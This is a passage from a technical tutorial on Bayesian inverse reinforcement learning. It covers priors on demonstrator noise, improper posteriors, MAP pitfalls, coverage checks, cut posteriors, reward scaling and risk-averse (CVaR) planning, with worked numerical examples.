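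When the observer knows where the other peak is, the sampler can propose jumps to it. A careful demonstrator and a contrary one with the opposite reward produce identical behaviour, so the sampler can propose reversing the signs of β and R together. If their priors are 90% and 10%, the sampler accepts on average one in nine proposed jumps to the contrary explanation and every proposed jump back. It therefore spends 10% of its time at the contrary explanation, which matches that explanation's posterior probability.

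### When the demonstrator makes no mistakes

Suppose option A is equally likely to be better or worse than B by 1, and a demonstrator picks A every time. If A is better, the likelihood of these choices rises toward 1 as β grows. Under a flat prior on β from zero to infinity, the likelihood therefore integrates to infinity and can't be normalized. The posterior is improper, so it doesn't define probabilities for the reward or β.

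A sampler may still return numbers when the posterior is improper. Vehtari fitted a standard choice model without priors to ten perfectly separated data points, and the sampled coefficients mostly fell between 10²³ and 10⁴⁶. With a normal prior of standard deviation 10, their average was 15. Speckman, Lee and Sun (2009), in *Existence of the MLE and Propriety of Posteriors*, study exactly when such posteriors arise in a wide class of choice models.

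In the example with A and B, a single mistake is enough to make the total finite. But if a constant reward has any prior probability, a flat prior on β gives an infinite total whatever the demonstrator does, because β has no effect on the choices predicted under that reward.

Cutting off the flat prior at some large number makes the posterior proper, but the cutoff can then determine the answer. After a single choice of A, the results are:

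| Prior on β | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| Flat from 0 to 10 | 93% |
| Flat from 0 to 100 | 99.3% |
| Flat from 0 to 1,000 | 99.93% |
| Exponential with mean 2 | 79% |

The flat prior from 0 to 100 is less cautious than it looks, because it assumes a 90% chance that β is above 10, where the demonstrator almost never makes a mistake. A prior is easier to judge when β is translated into how often the demonstrator picks the better option. In this example, that is 57% of the time when β is 0.3 and 99.3% when β is 5. The exponential prior puts 14% of demonstrators below 57% and 8% above 99.3%, which an observer can compare with what they know about people doing similar tasks.

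### Why the most probable pair can mislead

Brown and Niekum list averaging the samples and taking the most probable one as two common ways to reduce a sampled posterior to a single reward. When the demonstrator's parameters φ are also unknown, the most probable pair of R and φ may contain a reward that is improbable overall.

Suppose reward A has a posterior probability of 60%, spread evenly over values of β from 4 to 8, and reward B has 40%, spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The density is 0.6/4 = 0.15 for A and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for B. The pairs of reward and β with the highest density therefore all contain B, although A is the more probable reward. B has the higher density because it fits only a narrow range of demonstrators, but a reward's total probability depends on the width of that range as well as the density.

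The most probable pair also depends on how the observer measures noise. Switching from β to its logarithm multiplies each density by β, so the highest density becomes 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 for A and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for B. The most probable pair now contains A, although the data and the prior are the same. Marginalizing over β gives A a probability of 60% on either scale.

### Varying the prior on the demonstrator

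An observer can check how much the inferred reward depends on the data by changing the prior on φ and seeing whether the distribution over rewards changes. This rarely requires rerunning the sampler. The observer can multiply each existing sample's weight by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, as long as enough of the samples have values of φ that are likely under the new prior.

The next table does this for three sets of choices between A and B. In the first two rows, the demonstrator has a β of either 5 or 0.3, and the less reliable type is the one with 0.3. In the last row, the types are careful and contrary, with a β of 5 or −5. The figures are the probability that A is better:

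| Choices observed | Less reliable type given 10% | Given 50% | Given 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on 7 of 12 occasions | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| A on the only occasion | 95% | 78% | 62% |
| B on 12 of 12 occasions | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The data are sufficient in the first row. Observing more of the demonstrator's choices would help in the second row but not in the last, where the observer needs some other kind of evidence.

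An answer that stays stable when the prior changes doesn't prove that the observer has considered the right types of demonstrator. If the demonstrator is contrary and the observer has left that type out, no change to the prior on the other types will reveal the mistake.

### Simulating demonstrators

The observer can also test the whole procedure on simulated demonstrators whose rewards are known. The observer draws a reward and a φ from the prior, simulates demonstrations, computes the posterior, and records whether the 90% credible set contains the true reward. Within the family, the set should contain it 90% of the time on average, so a clear shortfall means that the sampler, the approximation or the code is faulty. With 100 simulations, the measured coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points. It helps to record coverage separately for each type of demonstrator, because good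 coverage for common types can hide poor coverage for a rare one.

It is important to measure coverage for the reward itself, because coverage can be much higher for the predicted actions. In the 2026 gridworld tests by Bajgar and colleagues, AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the demonstrator's true action probabilities 73% of the time, but the true reward in only 52% of states.

No theorem guarantees coverage for demonstrators outside the model family, but simulating them shows which omissions matter. Suppose the observer allows for a β of 5 or 0.3, but the simulated people choose once, with an 88% chance of picking the better option, and then repeat that choice out of habit. After twelve identical choices, the observer is 99.996% sure that the chosen option is better, but is right only 88% of the time. The 90% and 99.9% credible sets both contain only that option, so both have 88% coverage.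 This is close to the target for the 90% set but well below it for the 99.9% set, so checking several levels reveals overconfidence that checking only the 90% level would miss.

### Comparing predicted and observed mistakes

A demonstrator model predicts what kinds of mistakes people make as well as how many. Under the Boltzmann rule, mistakes should be rarer when they lose more reward, and independent from one occasion to the next. An observer can simulate demonstrations from the posterior samples and compare their patterns of mistakes with those in the real demonstrations.

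For example, a person might pick A seven times and then B five times. An observer who only counts the choices will infer a low β and find that it fits well. But if the choices were independent, a sequence with these counts would have about six switches on average. Only 2 of the 792 possible orders have a single switch, a chance of 0.25%. The person probably changed their mind or learned something halfway through, in which case no constant β describes them.

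This kind of check can expose habits, learning and short horizons. It can't expose a contrary demonstrator.

### Learning β on known tasks and leaving it there

Sometimes the observer also has choices K from tasks with a known reward, as in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments. Full joint inference uses K to learn about φ and then revises φ in the light of the new demonstrations D. A cut posterior blocks that revision:

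p_cut(R) = ∫ p(R | D, φ) p(φ | K) dφ

The observer still averages over φ, but the weights come only from the known tasks. Unlike fixing β at its best estimate, this carries the uncertainty that remains after those tasks into the inference about the reward.

Cutting helps when the observer trusts the known tasks more than the model of the new one. Suppose the known tasks give a 90% probability to a β of 5 and 10% to 0.3. In the new task, the person chooses A over B once. They also choose between two roads 12 times and take each road six times, because the better road depends on the weather, which the observer's reward function leaves out. With full inference, the observer attributes the even split to carelessness, concludes that β is 0.3, and gives A only a 57% probability of being better. The cut posterior keeps the 90% probability that β is 5 and gives A a 95% probability of being better.

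But suppose the person really was careless in the new task and picked A on 7 of 12 occasions. Full inference takes this inconsistency into account and gives A 65%. The cut posterior gives A 96% because it ignores the inconsistency when estimating φ. Cutting protects φ from errors in the reward model by discarding evidence, and the argument that a correct joint posterior has the right coverage no longer applies. If the two answers differ a lot, the observer should find out why before using either.

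A cut posterior also takes more computation. The observer has to draw many values of φ using the known tasks and run a separate sampler over rewards for each. Leaving φ out of the updates in a single chain generally gives the wrong distribution.

### Putting rewards on a shared scale

A robot can maximize its expected return by planning with the mean reward under the posterior, a result that *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) credits to Ramachandran and Amir. But the mean makes sense only if all the rewards are on the same scale.

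Suppose there is a 40% probability that Alice is careful, with a β of 5, and likes the café better than donuts by 1. There is a 60% probability that she is careless, with a β of 0.3, and likes donuts better by 1. Her expected reward is then higher for donuts by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the observer sampled the product of β and the reward and forgot to divide by β, the café would seem better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.82. The robot would take Alice to the café because she is more consistent under the hypothesis in which she prefers it.

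Dividing by β requires a convention for the size of a reward, such as unit-length weights. The convention was harmless for predicting choices, but here it determines how much each hypothesis counts. Using it assumes that Alice's preferences are about equally strong under both hypotheses, which the observer can't confirm from her choices.

### Cautious policies

The mean reward can also hide a small chance of something terrible. One alternative is to maximize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst part of the posterior, such as the worst 10%. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two aims by maximizing

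λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where λ is between 0 and 1. For a finite set of sampled rewards, they solve this exactly as a linear program.

In the three-by-three grid, the observer who allowed a 10% chance of random movement gave the top middle tile a 3% probability of being dangerous. A robot can cross that tile, which is worth 9 if it is harmless and −21 if it is dangerous, or take the detour, which is worth 7.29 either way:

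| Route | Mean return | Average over the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Across the tile | 0.97 × 9 − 0.03 × 21 = 8.10 | 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 21 = 0 |
| Detour | 7.29 | 7.29 |

The best policy for the mean reward crosses the tile, and the cautious policy takes the detour. Under the combined formula, crossing scores higher than the detour only if λ is above 0.9.

The prior on the demonstrator also affects this decision. With a 50% chance of random movement, the probability of danger is 18%, so crossing is worth only 3.6 on average and both policies take the detour. If the observer had instead fixed β at 3, the probability of danger would be about one in 10³⁷, and even the cautious policy would cross, because caution about the reward can't protect a robot against a possibility that the demonstrator model has all but ruled out.

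Cautious planning also needs a reference point for comparing rewards across hypotheses. Suppose A is worth 2 and B is worth 0 under one hypothesis, while A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 under another. Adding the same constant to both options under the second hypothesis doesn't change the choices it predicts, but it can change which option has the better worst case. If the constant is 5, the worst cases are 2 for A and 0 for B, so a robot that maximizes the worst case picks A. If the constant is −5, the worst cases are −5 for A and −4 for B, so the robot picks B.

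*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which infers the intended reward from the one a designer wrote, therefore measures each reward against a baseline, such as the robot's initial state or typical behaviour in the training environment. Typical behaviour worked best in its tests, probably because the test environments resembled the training ones. Brown and colleagues' method can instead subtract the demonstrator's own return. In one of their gridworlds, the demonstrator had visited only white tiles and never red ones. Fully cautious planning avoided red tiles with this subtraction, but without it took a short cut through one, because the white tiles might have low reward too.

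Caution helped modestly in at least one test where the demonstrator model was correct. In Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 gridworlds, random behaviour scored 0 and the best policy under the true reward scored 100. Using ValueWalk's samples, the cautious policy averaged 62.1 over the worst 10% of the posterior, compared with 59.9 for the policy based on the mean. Under the true reward, the two policies scored almost the same, 75.8 and 75.4.

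*Inverse Reward Design* points out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Asking the person can be better than either taking the risk or staying away. Brown and colleagues had already proposed a way to choose the question in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each state, their method computes how much the robot's current policy would lose under each sampled reward, then asks for a demonstration in the state where the 95th percentile of that loss is highest. It stops asking once this figure is below a chosen limit in every state. They kept β fixed, but the same calculation works with samples from a joint posterior, and the robot would then also ask about states where the risk depends on how reliable the demonstrator was.
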